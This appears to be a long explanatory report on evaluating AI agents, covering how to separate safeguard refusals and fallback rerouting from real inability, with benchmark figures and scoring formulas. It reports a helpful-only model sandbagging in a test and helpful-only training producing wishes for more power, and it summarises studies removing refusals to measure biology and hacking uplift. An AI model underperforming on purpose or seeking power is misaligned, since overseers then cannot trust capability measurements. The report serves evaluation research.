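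Removing refusals shows what a model can already do, but an attacker who has the weights can also train it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of both at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers made one version that almost never refused, and others with extra training in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

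On a test of long answers about planning biological attacks, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused, while the version with extra biology training scored above the human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute that version's gains across the biology tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to new skill. It remained below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where refusals had been rare, so the weakness there seems to reflect a lack of skill rather than refusals.

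The biology-trained version beat a helpful-only version of o3, an older OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. The hacking version also did worse than o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the capability level that requires its stronger safeguards, and this comparison contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The results are too old to show what current models can do, but the method is still useful because it tests refusal and skill separately.

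### How developers use these versions

Anthropic tested several *snapshots* of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in early 2026. Snapshots are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Some had gone through broad safety training, others were helpful-only, and one was the final release candidate. Anthropic ran each snapshot several times in the agentic tests.

Testing several snapshots of a model helps explain a low score. If the release candidate fails and every helpful-only snapshot succeeds, refusals are a likely cause. If all the snapshots fail, including the release candidate, it becomes more plausible that the model can't do the task. The comparison is imperfect because the snapshots may also differ in skill.

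OpenAI's approach depends on how severe a risk it is assessing. For the most serious biology risks, OpenAI reports scores from a helpful-only GPT-6 Astra, because it trained the released model to refuse many tasks in that area. On four tests, it published scores for both versions:

| Test | Released Astra | Helpful-only Astra | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on the protein SHP2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
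| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a bacterial virus (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Protein binding, hard cases | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30% |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on one, so refusals probably did not lower these scores much. Neither version came close to a threshold. On the protein-binding test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%, so a steady lack of skill does not fully explain Astra's zero either. OpenAI is retiring that test.

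For less severe biology risks, OpenAI instead reports the released model's score and a second score with refusals counted as correct. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, or 90% with refusals counted as correct. The threshold of 80% falls between the two scores. A helpful-only score would have narrowed the range, but OpenAI published none for this test.

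Outside specialists sometimes get similar versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release snapshots of Sol and a "railfree" version, with OpenAI's biology filters disabled. OpenAI doesn't define "railfree", but the term presumably means the version had little or no refusal training.

The railfree version set a record on the ABC-Bench task about getting past the safety screening of DNA orders. Several ordinary models had refused every attempt at that task, so their results did not measure their skill.

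On *ReproBAIT*, in which an agent must rebuild published biology models from scientific papers, the railfree version scored 85%, only three points above GPT-5.5. SecureBio also reported record scores on several expert-level question sets, including 53.5% on a virology test and 68.3% on a general biology test. OpenAI doesn't state whether Sol or the railfree version achieved each of these records, so readers can't calculate how much the absence of refusals contributed to them.

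### How a helpful-only model can mislead

Developers make a helpful-only model by training it differently from the released one or by altering it afterwards, and either can change its skill as well as its willingness to comply. Dombrowski and colleagues compared two ways of removing refusals and found that one left models noticeably worse at answering harmless open-ended questions. A tester who used only that method could mistake part of the damage for the original model's lack of ability.

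The tested version may also be an early snapshot that lacks what the model learned later in training, so the released model may succeed where it failed. Even late snapshots can differ a little from the released model. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final copy of gpt-oss and caution that their figures are not exactly comparable with those for the released model.

Some helpful-only models still refuse. Researchers tested helpful-only versions of several Claude and Qwen models and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often declined harmful requests and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. Some models complied but expressed regret when asked about it afterwards. A tester who assumes that "helpful-only" means no refusals could mistake the remaining refusals for inability, so these runs need the same checks as any others.

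The helpful-only Opus 4.5 also *sandbagged*, meaning it deliberately did worse than it could. The researchers gave models simple arithmetic, a goal, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of correct answers and underperformed much more often than the released Opus 4.5, which often recognised the situation as a test and rejected its premise.

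Removing refusals can therefore introduce a new cause of low scores. This result doesn't mean that helpful-only models usually hide their skills, since most coding benchmarks give an agent no such reason to fail. The other helpful-only models in the comparison sandbagged about as often as their ordinary versions, or less often.

The same researchers also trained helpful-only models. Simply training a model to comply with harmful requests often had side effects, such as agreeing with a user's delusions or expressing a wish for more power. Extra training on harmless data did not cause the serious forms of these side effects. Adding training on a written description of the intended character reduced most of the problems, but some of the resulting models sandbagged more. How a developer made its helpful-only model therefore matters when interpreting the model's scores, but system cards rarely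 describe this in much detail.

An old snapshot, leftover refusals, lost skill and sandbagging all make a model look less capable than it is. A helpful-only model's scores can therefore be too low, though its low scores are still better evidence of inability than those of a shipped product. It is sensible to test the released model as well and use the higher score, as OpenAI did with Astra on the SHP2 test, where the released model did better.

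### GPT-5.6-Cyber did not always beat Sol

GPT-5.6-Cyber differs from Sol in more than its refusals. OpenAI also trained it on specialised security work, such as finding unknown flaws and building chains of exploits, so any difference between the two models' results reflects changes in both willingness and skill.

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym and on an internal test in which the model has to find the most damaging exploit it can in the current release of an open-source program. But it did worse on another internal test, in which an agent searches a program for flaws, demonstrates one and writes a report. OpenAI believes it scored lower because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. If so, the lower score reflects how the model writes reports more than a weakness at finding flaws.

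Sol also did best on ExploitBench with the usual limit of 300 turns. It ran through Daybreak Blue, without cyber filters but with its trained refusals. When OpenAI doubled the limit to 600 turns, the gap between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed, so some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's deficit came from running out of turns.

Sol completed only 2% of OpenAI's advanced security requests, but with the same access level it was better at building browser exploits on ExploitBench than a model that completed 95% of those requests. OpenAI's requests explicitly ask for attack tools, including some for use on live systems, while ExploitBench provides a known flaw in a contained test environment. A model's refusal rate on single prompts can therefore be a very poor guide to how often it will refuse an agent task.

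The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* interprets the mixed results as showing that the specialist model is better at narrow offensive work but not at every related task. Testers should therefore run both models, because a claim that OpenAI's models cannot do some security task would be weak if it relied on GPT-5.6-Cyber alone, even though that model refuses far less.

### What outside evaluators can get

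Most people who run benchmarks have no access to helpful-only models. The closest alternative is usually a programme for approved security professionals. OpenAI's began as Trusted Access for Cyber, and in August 2026 the company expanded its Daybreak programme into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. GPT-5.6-Cyber is available only through Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

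Applicants must undergo identity checks and agree to monitoring and limits on use. Individual users have also needed a hardware security key since September 2026. Both levels are for authorised security work, so an academic who wants to measure a product's capabilities may have to persuade OpenAI that a benchmark qualifies. Anthropic has a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program.

Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't help with the biology tasks in a mixed benchmark such as Terminal-Bench, and it can bring new interventions. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to run Codex in auto-review mode, which checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run and can block those that look destructive. Benchmark tasks often need such permissions, so a tester who accepts the default could lose runs to this check even after removing the cyber filters.

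Evaluators can also get access late. The Next Web reports that OpenAI first gave Sol to 20 partners approved by the US government. At that point, other evaluators could not have tested the model, with or without filters, to check the company's claims.

UK AISI has run cyber tests with providers' safeguards disabled, and OpenAI gave it early access to Sol. Sol scored 95% on the institute's expert-level hacking challenges and completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's account of these tests doesn't mention whether its filters were on. This matters little for the hacking challenges, because safeguards could have lowered Sol's score by at most five points.

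Whether the filters were on matters more for a second simulated network, which Sol never fully broke into. Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of its ten attempts, so neither refusals nor filters stopped those attempts early. A filter could still have cut them off near the end, because flags can come late in a run. If the filters were off, the failure points to a limit in the model or in the time and tools it had, but if they were on, it is much weaker evidence that Sol could not finish the attack.

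## How can an evaluator tell a refusal from an inability?

A tester who can't run the agent without its safeguards has to rely on the records of failed runs. Sometimes these contain an error code from the provider's filter, which almost certainly means the filter blocked the run. Often they contain only a closing remark from the agent that it "can't" do the task, which could be a refusal or an honest report of failure.

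### Provider codes and the record of served models

A refusal code from the provider is the strongest evidence of a refusal because it comes from the system that intervened, so the evaluator doesn't have to interpret the agent's words. It doesn't show that the run would have passed without the intervention. A missing code is much weaker evidence of inability, since a model's own refusal may not produce a code and the harness may not save one.

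Codes returned by the API can also help separate a filter's refusals from the model's. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduces a Safety Index and distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, so any refusal by an open-weight model must come from the model itself. A refusal from a proprietary endpoint could come from the model or a filter, and the tester depends on what the API returns to tell which.

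The Safety Index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It can therefore help show which models refused, but not whether they could have done the task. Artificial Analysis has left malicious tool calls for a future version, so its results may not apply to long agent runs.

Without a provider's code, the pattern of refusals gives some indication of their source. *RefusalBench* sent identical biology prompts to 19 models in May 2026 and found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high with Anthropic's API as with other providers (plausible range 6 to 78, allowing for the small number of models). Of Anthropic's strict refusals, 99.8% had the same reason code, "safety_policy". *RefusalBench* attributes the difference to the access path rather than the model's weights. A filter would produce such uniform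 codes, but a model trained on a single policy might too, and the codes apparently came from the study's own adjudication.

The record of which model served each request is almost as reliable as a refusal code. It can prove that Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 at a given turn, but not that Fable 5 would have succeeded. According to Anthropic's June system card (2026), some Claude interfaces always fall back to an Opus model, and users can't turn this off. These interfaces emit a session event at each switch, so a tester has to save both the events and the agent's answers.

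### An automatic refusal detector

Where there is no code, testers often look for runs that end before any tool call and for typical refusal phrases. *Beyond Success Rate* combines these signals in a test on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges from four competitions. Each model attempted every challenge three times, for 117 runs per model. The test used a simple custom agent rather than Claude Code or Codex, and called OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs directly.

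The refusal count works like this:

1. After each reply, the detector checks whether the model wrote some text, made no tool call, and used a phrase from a list of apologies, statements of inability and references to policy.
2. A reply also counts as a refusal if the provider returned the code "content_filter".
3. The first refusal that reaches the agent's control loop ends the run, and the benchmark scores whatever the agent has produced so far.
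4. For Cybench, the researchers report only failed runs in which the final reply matches the text check or the log contains a content-filter event. These runs remain failures in the success rate.

The published success rates and refusal counts imply this breakdown:

| Model | Passed | Labelled refusals | Other failures | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 (6%) | 0 | 20.6 |
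| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 (9%) | 14 | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 | 5 (4%) | 23 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 (33%) | 1 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 (91%) | 0 | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 (100%) | 0 | 0.0 |

Fable 5's 0% result is easy to interpret because the model refused all 117 runs before making a tool call. The runs cost $1.64 in total. Anthropic's API has no automatic fallback by default, so no other model took over. The researchers attribute the 0% to the policy filter and don't treat it as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

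Sol's refusals are nearly as clear. Sol averaged 1.4 tool calls per run overall, so its 106 refused runs can't have averaged more than about 1.5 calls each, which means it had barely started on most of them.

A run can lack tool calls for reasons other than refusal. MiniMax M3 lost six Cybench runs to timeouts and other connection or data errors, and such errors can occur before the agent has done anything. An agent may also answer from memory. Sol earned 50.5% of the points on questions from BOTS v1, the researchers' second benchmark, without any tools.

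GPT-5.5's seven labelled refusals are harder to judge. They account for all its failures, but its runs averaged about 21 tool calls. The phrase list includes statements of inability, so an agent that worked on a challenge and then wrote "I can't find the flag" could count as refusing. The published counts don't rule this out for any of the seven.

The detector can also lower the score it is meant to explain by ending a run too early. An agent might write "I can't open this file, so I'll try another way" and plan to issue the command in its next reply, but if the detector matches the phrase, the run ends before that reply. Labelling the runs after they finish avoids this problem. The researchers call the text check a heuristic.

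### Refusals on BOTS v1

BOTS v1 tests defensive work. The agent searches the records of simulated attacks on a company and answers 31 questions, with three runs per question. After a wrong answer, it gets a hint and can try again. A later correct answer earns the question's points minus the points deducted for hints.

*Beyond Success Rate* flags a run if any reply or filter event counts as a refusal, even if the agent later succeeds. Fable 5 could therefore have refusals in 5 of its 93 runs and still earn 88.4% of the points. Its accuracy was 95.7%, so only four runs ended without a correct answer, and at least one of the five flagged runs must have ended correctly. Presumably the refusal in that run never reached the control loop, because the loop would have ended the run.

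The refusal counts for the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable. Cybench's count leaves out any refusal that the agent overcame.

### The same models after account verification

Around 20 July 2026, the researchers' account passed the first tier of OpenAI's identity checks, and they tested the three GPT-5.6 models again:

| Model | Cybench before | Cybench after | BOTS v1 before | BOTS v1 after |
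|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

Sol's 78-point rise on Cybench strongly supports the refusal labels, because verification shouldn't help a model that lacks the skill. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, and the researchers don't attribute the changes to verification alone. All three models lost 12 to 14 points on BOTS v1, where none of them had refused before, so something else probably changed too. But a change of that size is far too small to explain Sol's rise.

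After verification, Sol still failed 15 Cybench runs. If those failures came from inability rather than refusal, some of the 106 runs it had refused earlier would have failed anyway. The 11 runs it completed before verification all passed, which suggests they were on easier challenges or Sol was lucky.

### When "I can't" means "I tried and failed"

Models sometimes refuse because they are unsure of an answer, rather than for safety reasons. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, OpenAI reported that Claude models refused in this way up to 70% of the time on tests of whether they make up facts. A phrase search designed to find safety refusals could easily count these answers too.

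Some text in agent logs can also be mistaken for a refusal, such as "connection refused", a standard network error that an agent may repeat in its reply. A tester can check the agent's explanation against the rest of the log. If the agent reports that it can't reach a server and the log shows several failed connections, the explanation is probably true. A refusal is more likely if the agent cites a policy or possible harm, or if the obstacle it describes never appears in the log.

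False alarms matter most when refusals are rare. Suppose a phrase search finds 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs. In 1,000 runs with 10 refusals, it flags 9 real ones and about 20 false ones, so over two-thirds of its flags are wrong. If 500 of the runs are refusals, it flags 450 real ones and only 10 false ones. The same search can therefore work well on a hacking benchmark and badly on a general coding benchmark.

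Phrase searches also miss refusals. The detector in *Beyond Success Rate* ignores any reply that contains a tool call, so its text check would miss a reply in which the agent declines and saves a note explaining why.

### Reading the transcripts

Testers can usually find refusals with no code and no typical phrase only by reading the transcript. They can read it themselves or have another language model, known as a judge, do it. Reading takes more time or money than searching for codes, and the result depends on what the tester asks.

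A judge built for safety tests may not distinguish a refusal from an inability. DataRobot's *safety_refusal* describes a judge that labels a response "SAFE" if the agent refused, deflected or responded harmlessly. An agent that tried to write an exploit and produced harmless, broken code might get the same label as one that declined. To separate the two, a judge has to decide whether the agent declined any part of the task and whether it made a serious attempt.

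DataRobot warns that a content filter can also reject some harmful prompts when the software sends them to the judge. It marks those cases as inconclusive instead of scoring them zero. A tester who dropped them would lose mainly the security and biology runs, where refusals are most likely.

Automatic graders also make errors that can change how models compare. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Claude models performed on par with its own o3 after accounting for the grader's errors.

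*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 public collections of prompts that ask for malicious code. None reported Fleiss' kappa or a similar measure of agreement for its refusal labels, and the field lacks human labels to check the judge models against. Young and Moody recommend using several judges from different vendors, because a judge can be biased when it assesses output from its own model family. A rule might require three of five judges to agree. Scale Labs' *Fortress*, a test of safeguards against serious misuse, also uses a panel of judges, with separate grading criteria for each prompt, instead of "brittle keyword-based checks".

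Fleiss' kappa corrects the judges' agreement for the amount expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters a lot when refusals are rare. Suppose two judges each label 2% of runs as refusals and agree on 97% of all runs. Random labels at those rates would agree on 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.1% of runs, so κ is only about 0.23. In 1,000 runs, at least one judge would flag 35 runs as refusals, and both would flag only 5 of those.

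### Partial, half-hearted and late refusals

Even on a careful reading, some runs are neither clear refusals nor clear failures. An agent may find and explain a flaw, then decline to write the exploit. A yes-or-no label hides the work it completed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* reports that the original version of this test of excessive caution had two people and a GPT-4 judge rate answers on a four-level scale. In an agent test, labeling each stage separately would be more informative. The finished stages would then count as evidence of ability, while the agent's ability at the declined stage would remain unknown.

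A half-hearted attempt is harder to recognise. The agent might warn that the task looks like an attack, run two commands, and submit a wrong answer. There is no filter code, the log contains tool calls, and the final reply may not mention the warning. The detector used on Cybench would count this as an ordinary failure. One clue is that the agent takes far fewer steps than the same model usually takes on tasks it fails. ExploitGym's Opus 4.7 runs fit this pattern, but a model that gives up easily would look the same. A tester can repeat the task with a clear statement of what the agent is allowed to attack and see whether it works longer. If it doesn't, the cause is still uncertain, because the model may not have believed the statement.

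A refusal can also come late in a run that was already going badly. For Cybench, *Beyond Success Rate* would label such a run a refusal if the last reply matched, even after hours of fruitless work. How much that refusal cost depends on how often similar runs recover:

chance of a pass lost ≈ runs that passed after that point ÷ runs still going at that point

To estimate how likely a refused run was to pass otherwise, the tester has to use uninterrupted runs of the same model on tasks of similar difficulty. In a June test, Opus 4.8 had passed 55.6% of its Cybench runs after spending $0.80 per run, and 74.4% with the full budget of $2.10. Of the 52 runs that hadn't passed at $0.80, 22 (42%) passed later. Some of the 52 had probably ended already, so the rate among those still going was higher. A run stopped by a refusal at that point would therefore lose a substantial chance of passing.

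A refusal after 80 tool calls would matter less for most of the models in the study, because nearly all their successes came within about 50 calls. But DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving challenges after more than 800.

### When repeating the run helps

Repeating a run can reveal an ability if the safeguard intervenes inconsistently, as OpenAI's filter did on Terminal-Bench. Let r be the chance that a safeguard stops a run of a given task. If the runs are independent, then:

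chance that at least one of k runs goes uninterrupted = 1 − rᵏ

If each run has a 50% chance of being interrupted (r = 50%), three runs give an 88% chance of at least one uninterrupted attempt, and five give 97%. At r = 90%, reaching 95% takes 29 runs. At r = 100%, no number of runs will produce an uninterrupted attempt. Fable 5 refused all 117 Cybench runs, three for each of 39 challenges, so a fourth run per challenge would almost certainly have added 39 more refusals.

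The runs may not be independent, either, because OpenAI's account-level checks can stop later runs more often than earlier ones.

Analysing only the uninterrupted runs can also give the wrong answer if the filter tends to react late in a run, as it did on ExploitBench. Suppose an agent gets close to an exploit in half its runs and gets stuck early in the other half, and the filter stops every run that gets close. All the uninterrupted runs will then be failures, and a tester who analyses only those will wrongly conclude that the model can't write the exploit.

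When a safeguard stops every run, more attempts won't show whether the agent could do the task. The cleanest solution is to change the tester's access, as the comparison before and after verification shows. Otherwise, the tester can use a harmless task that needs the same skills. Scale Labs pairs each harmful prompt in Fortress with a harmless one to detect excessive refusals, and a capability test could use similar pairs. If the agent succeeds at the harmless task, inability is a less likely explanation for its failure on the harmful one, but it is still possible because the harmful task may need additional skills.

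### Safeguards that act without notice

All these methods assume that a safeguard leaves some trace. If a safeguard silently weakens the answers, the log looks like an honest attempt by a less capable model. A phrase search or judge will find no refusal, and the agent may keep working until its time runs out.

Fable 5 seems to have launched with a safeguard of this kind for work on developing advanced AI models. The safeguard reportedly intervened without telling users. Sayash Kapoor, who researches AI evaluation, objected that testers could no longer tell whether the model had failed or the safeguard had blocked it.

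Anthropic soon changed the design. According to the revision notes in its system card, dated 11 June 2026, the card now describes a safeguard that triggers a fallback to an Opus model, and the AI-development safeguards are "no longer different in nature" from Fable 5's others. The notes don't describe how the original version worked or mention Kapoor's objection, but they do mention a deleted footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards. This suggests that those safeguards affected the model's own behaviour instead of just passing requests to another model.

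The current classifiers target work such as building systems to train large models and designing AI chips. Anthropic says they should not affect the vast majority of AI research. When they intervene, they now leave the same traces as the other classifiers, so testers can identify the affected runs.

When a safeguard leaves no trace, the only reliable check is to run the same tasks on a version without it. A tester could also compare scores on sensitive and ordinary tasks of similar difficulty, but a gap might mean that the model is worse at the sensitive subject. Kapoor's objection therefore still applies to any tests of AI-development skills that used Fable 5 with the original safeguard. Testers may not be able to tell from the logs which failures the safeguard caused, and customers can no longer rerun the tests on that version.

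## How should refused and rerouted runs be counted?

After finding the runs in which a safeguard intervened, a tester still has to decide how to score them, and this choice can greatly change a product's rank. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI published two scores for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when every refusal counted as a failure.

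### Refusals without a fallback

In the simpler case, no other model takes over after a block. Let N be the number of runs, S the number that pass, and R the number that fail after a safety intervention. The last column of the table shows the result of each rule for an agent with 200 runs, of which 90 pass and 30 fail after an intervention.

| Rule | Formula | N = 200, S = 90, R = 30 |
|---|---|---|
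| Count refused runs as failures | S ÷ N | 45% |
| Exclude refused runs | S ÷ (N − R) | 52.9% |
| Report a range | S ÷ N to (S + R) ÷ N | 45% to 60% |

The 45% measures the product's performance, while the 52.9% is an attempt to estimate the model's capability. The accuracy of that estimate depends on its assumption about the 30 missing results. The range requires no assumption about those results, but it does require that the safeguards did not affect the other 170 runs.

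The range leaves out chance error, so it is not a confidence interval. If the 200 runs are independent, each end has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 67%. More runs would shrink the chance error but not the 15-point gap between the two ends, which depends on how often the safeguards intervene.

R includes only runs that failed. Some runs pass despite an intervention, as 23 of GPT-5.6 Sol's did in Codex. A tester who excludes the flagged failures but keeps the flagged passes will inflate the score. Suppose 10 of the 90 passes in the example also involved an intervention. Excluding only the 30 flagged failures gives 90 ÷ 170, or 52.9%. Excluding all 40 flagged runs gives 80 ÷ 160, or 50%.

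### Why exclusion can mislead

Excluding refused runs gives the same result as assuming that they would have passed as often as the others. Let h be the share of the R runs that would have passed without the safeguard. The success rate without safeguards is then

C = (S + h × R) ÷ N

and the exclusion formula is correct only if h = S ÷ (N − R), which is 52.9% in the example. If the flagged tasks are harder than the rest and h is 20%, C is 48%, and exclusion overstates it by about 5 points. If they are easier and h is 80%, C is 57%, and exclusion understates it by about 4 points.

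It is hard to guess in advance whether excluding refused runs will raise or lower a score. Sol passed 92% of the flagged runs that it was able to finish, more than its average over all tasks, even though filters target advanced security and biology work, which suggests harder tasks. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 never refused its tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, but refused nearly all tasks on how pathogens evade immunity or resist drugs. A biology score that excludes refusals may therefore mostly reflect work on model organisms.

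Exclusion can also leave very few tasks. On LatchBio's TxBench-PP, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks. If a model passed 4 of 7, its score would be 57%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 90%, even if the seven were a random sample. LatchBio considered it hard to compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 numerically because so few results remained and the attempted problems differed in difficulty.

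Comparisons between products have a further problem, because each product loses different tasks. A fairer method is to exclude a task for every product if a safeguard intervened for any of them. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, did something similar with Fable 5. They compared it with other models on the "untouched" tasks, those it completed without Opus 4.8, and again on all tasks:

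| Agent | Untouched tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 22.8% | 22.0% |

GPT-5.5's scores suggest how hard the excluded tasks were. If its 23.8% covers only the tasks that Fable 5's filters did not divert, GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the diverted ones, so they were probably of average difficulty and excluding them caused little bias. GPT-5.5 also stays slightly ahead whether or not the diverted tasks are counted. A tester can run the same check with any model that the safeguards rarely interrupt, although a task can be hard for one model and easy for another.

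The published figures are not fully consistent. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 together passed 17.6% of the diverted tasks. With a pass rate of 22.8% on the other tasks and 22.0% overall, about 15% of tasks must have been diverted. The evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, so that figure probably counts something other than diverted tasks.

Repeated runs of the same task allow a better estimate than simple exclusion. Say that the 200 runs in the example are five attempts at each of 40 tasks, and that the 30 refusals fall as follows:

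- On four tasks, the safeguard stopped all five runs, 20 in total.
- On five tasks, it stopped two of the five runs, 10 in total. The agent passed 12 of the 15 runs that remained.
- On the other 31 tasks, it never intervened, and the agent passed 78 of 155 runs.

On the five partly blocked tasks, the agent passed 80% of its uninterrupted runs, so about 8 of the 10 stopped runs would probably have passed too. That raises the expected number of passes from 90 to 98. Nothing is known about the four fully blocked tasks, which could add 0 to 20 passes. The range therefore narrows from 45%–60% to 49%–59%. This method fails if the filter tends to stop runs that are close to succeeding.

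### Runs that another model finished

A rerouted run needs its own rules because it can pass with another model's help. Let F be the number of runs with a fallback and A the number of those that pass. S still counts all passing runs, including those A. Then:

fallback answers kept = S ÷ N

fallback runs scored as failures = (S − A) ÷ N

fallback runs excluded = (S − A) ÷ (N − F)

The calculation needs separate results for runs with and without a fallback, which developers often leave out. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and that 20.9% of runs had a fallback, but not how many of those runs passed. If all of them passed, Fable 5 passed 63.4% of all runs without a fallback (84.3 − 20.9). If every run without a fallback passed, that figure is 79.1% (100 − 20.9). Scoring fallback runs as failures therefore gives between 63.4% and 79.1%, while excluding them gives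 between 80.2% (63.4 ÷ 79.1) and 100%.

A published product score of 84.3% could therefore correspond to anything from 63.4% to 100%, depending on the counting rule and on a number that Anthropic must have but did not report.

Vals AI's results for the newer Fable 5.1 are more useful. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the score with fallback answers kept, the score with those runs as failures, and the number of affected runs. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 served as the fallback models. From these figures, a reader can recover the counts and calculate the rest:

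| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 267 | 262 |
| Runs with a fallback | 23 | 195 |
| Passes among them | 16 | 32 |
| Fallback answers kept | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Fallback runs scored as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Fallback runs excluded | 86.5% | 41.8% |

Vals AI calls the 267 runs "tasks", but Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, so the runs are presumably three attempts at each. SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running, which often involves the same system logs and network tools as security work.

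The three rules give results within 8 points of each other on Terminal-Bench, but on SRE Bench the highest result is almost four times the lowest. The 41.8% comes from 67 runs, which may have been on easier tasks. Only 16% of the fallback runs passed. This could be because the filters flagged the hardest problems, because the replacement models did badly at continuing half-finished work, or both.

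The blended score is not a safe minimum for the original model either, because the replacement may have solved tasks that the original would have failed. A range for the original model alone has to treat every fallback run as unknown:

(S − A) ÷ N to (S − A + F) ÷ N

For Fable 5.1, this gives a range of 79.0% to 87.6% on Terminal-Bench and 10.7% to 85.1% on SRE Bench. The SRE Bench result is almost useless for estimating what the model could do without its filters, but it measures the product well.

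Scoring a fallback run as a failure also ignores how much work each model did. A run in which Fable 5.1 handled 99 requests and Opus 5 handled one scores zero, the same as a run that Opus 5 handled alone.

### What evaluators did with Fable 5

Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers on about 8% of tasks toward Fable 5's score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that this score, 64.9 points, put Fable 5 first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 3.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

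Fable 5 would probably still have outscored Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in the index, if its rerouted questions had counted as failures. Fable 5 scored 53.3% with 9% of questions rerouted to Opus 4.8, which scored about 46% on the whole exam. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the rerouted questions, they contributed about 4 points, and counting them as failures would lower Fable 5's score to about 49%.

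Artificial Analysis now puts the fallback in the name of the entry, as in *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, which covers a model released in November 2026. This is sensible and easy to do, since a reader who sees only "Claude Fable 5.2" on a chart would have no reason to suspect that a second model contributed. The label would be better with the fallback share beside it, because a product with a 1% share is very different from one with a 40% share.

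Vals AI also ran Fable 5 with a fallback and disclosed it. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA and two broad knowledge tests as the benchmarks that the fallback mainly affected. Counting refusals as failures lowered the GPQA score by almost 38 points, but lowered the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average over many subjects can therefore hide the effect of safeguards.

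ARC Prize, which runs a series of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic's policy of keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days would have exposed the private questions. A score missing for this reason is not evidence about the model, and anyone who averages results across benchmarks should show that it is missing.

Unplanned choices about how to count refusals are worse. Caura.ai, an AI governance company, has ten models answer 200 questions and grade one another's answers out of 10. The questions are ordinary ones, not coding tasks, but they raise the same counting problem. In Caura.ai's *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026), Fable 5 returned six empty answers, which look like refusals. The other models graded them at around 1, and Caura.ai left those grades in the average.

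Fable 5 came third with 8.35, behind Opus 4.8 with 8.48. Without the six blanks, which made up 3% of its answers, its average would be about 8.58, enough for first place. The blanks lowered the average this much because a blank scores far below an ordinary weak answer. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, a refusal lowers the score no more than any other failure.

### The July relaunch

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its June launch and re-released it in July 2026 with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Two coding benchmarks then recorded very different losses.

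Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, about 10 points below the June result. Nearly all of the drop was on tasks that involve debugging running systems from their monitoring data, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On tasks that involve connecting software systems, it fell by only 2 points. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which flags harmless debugging requests more often and sends them to Opus 4.8.

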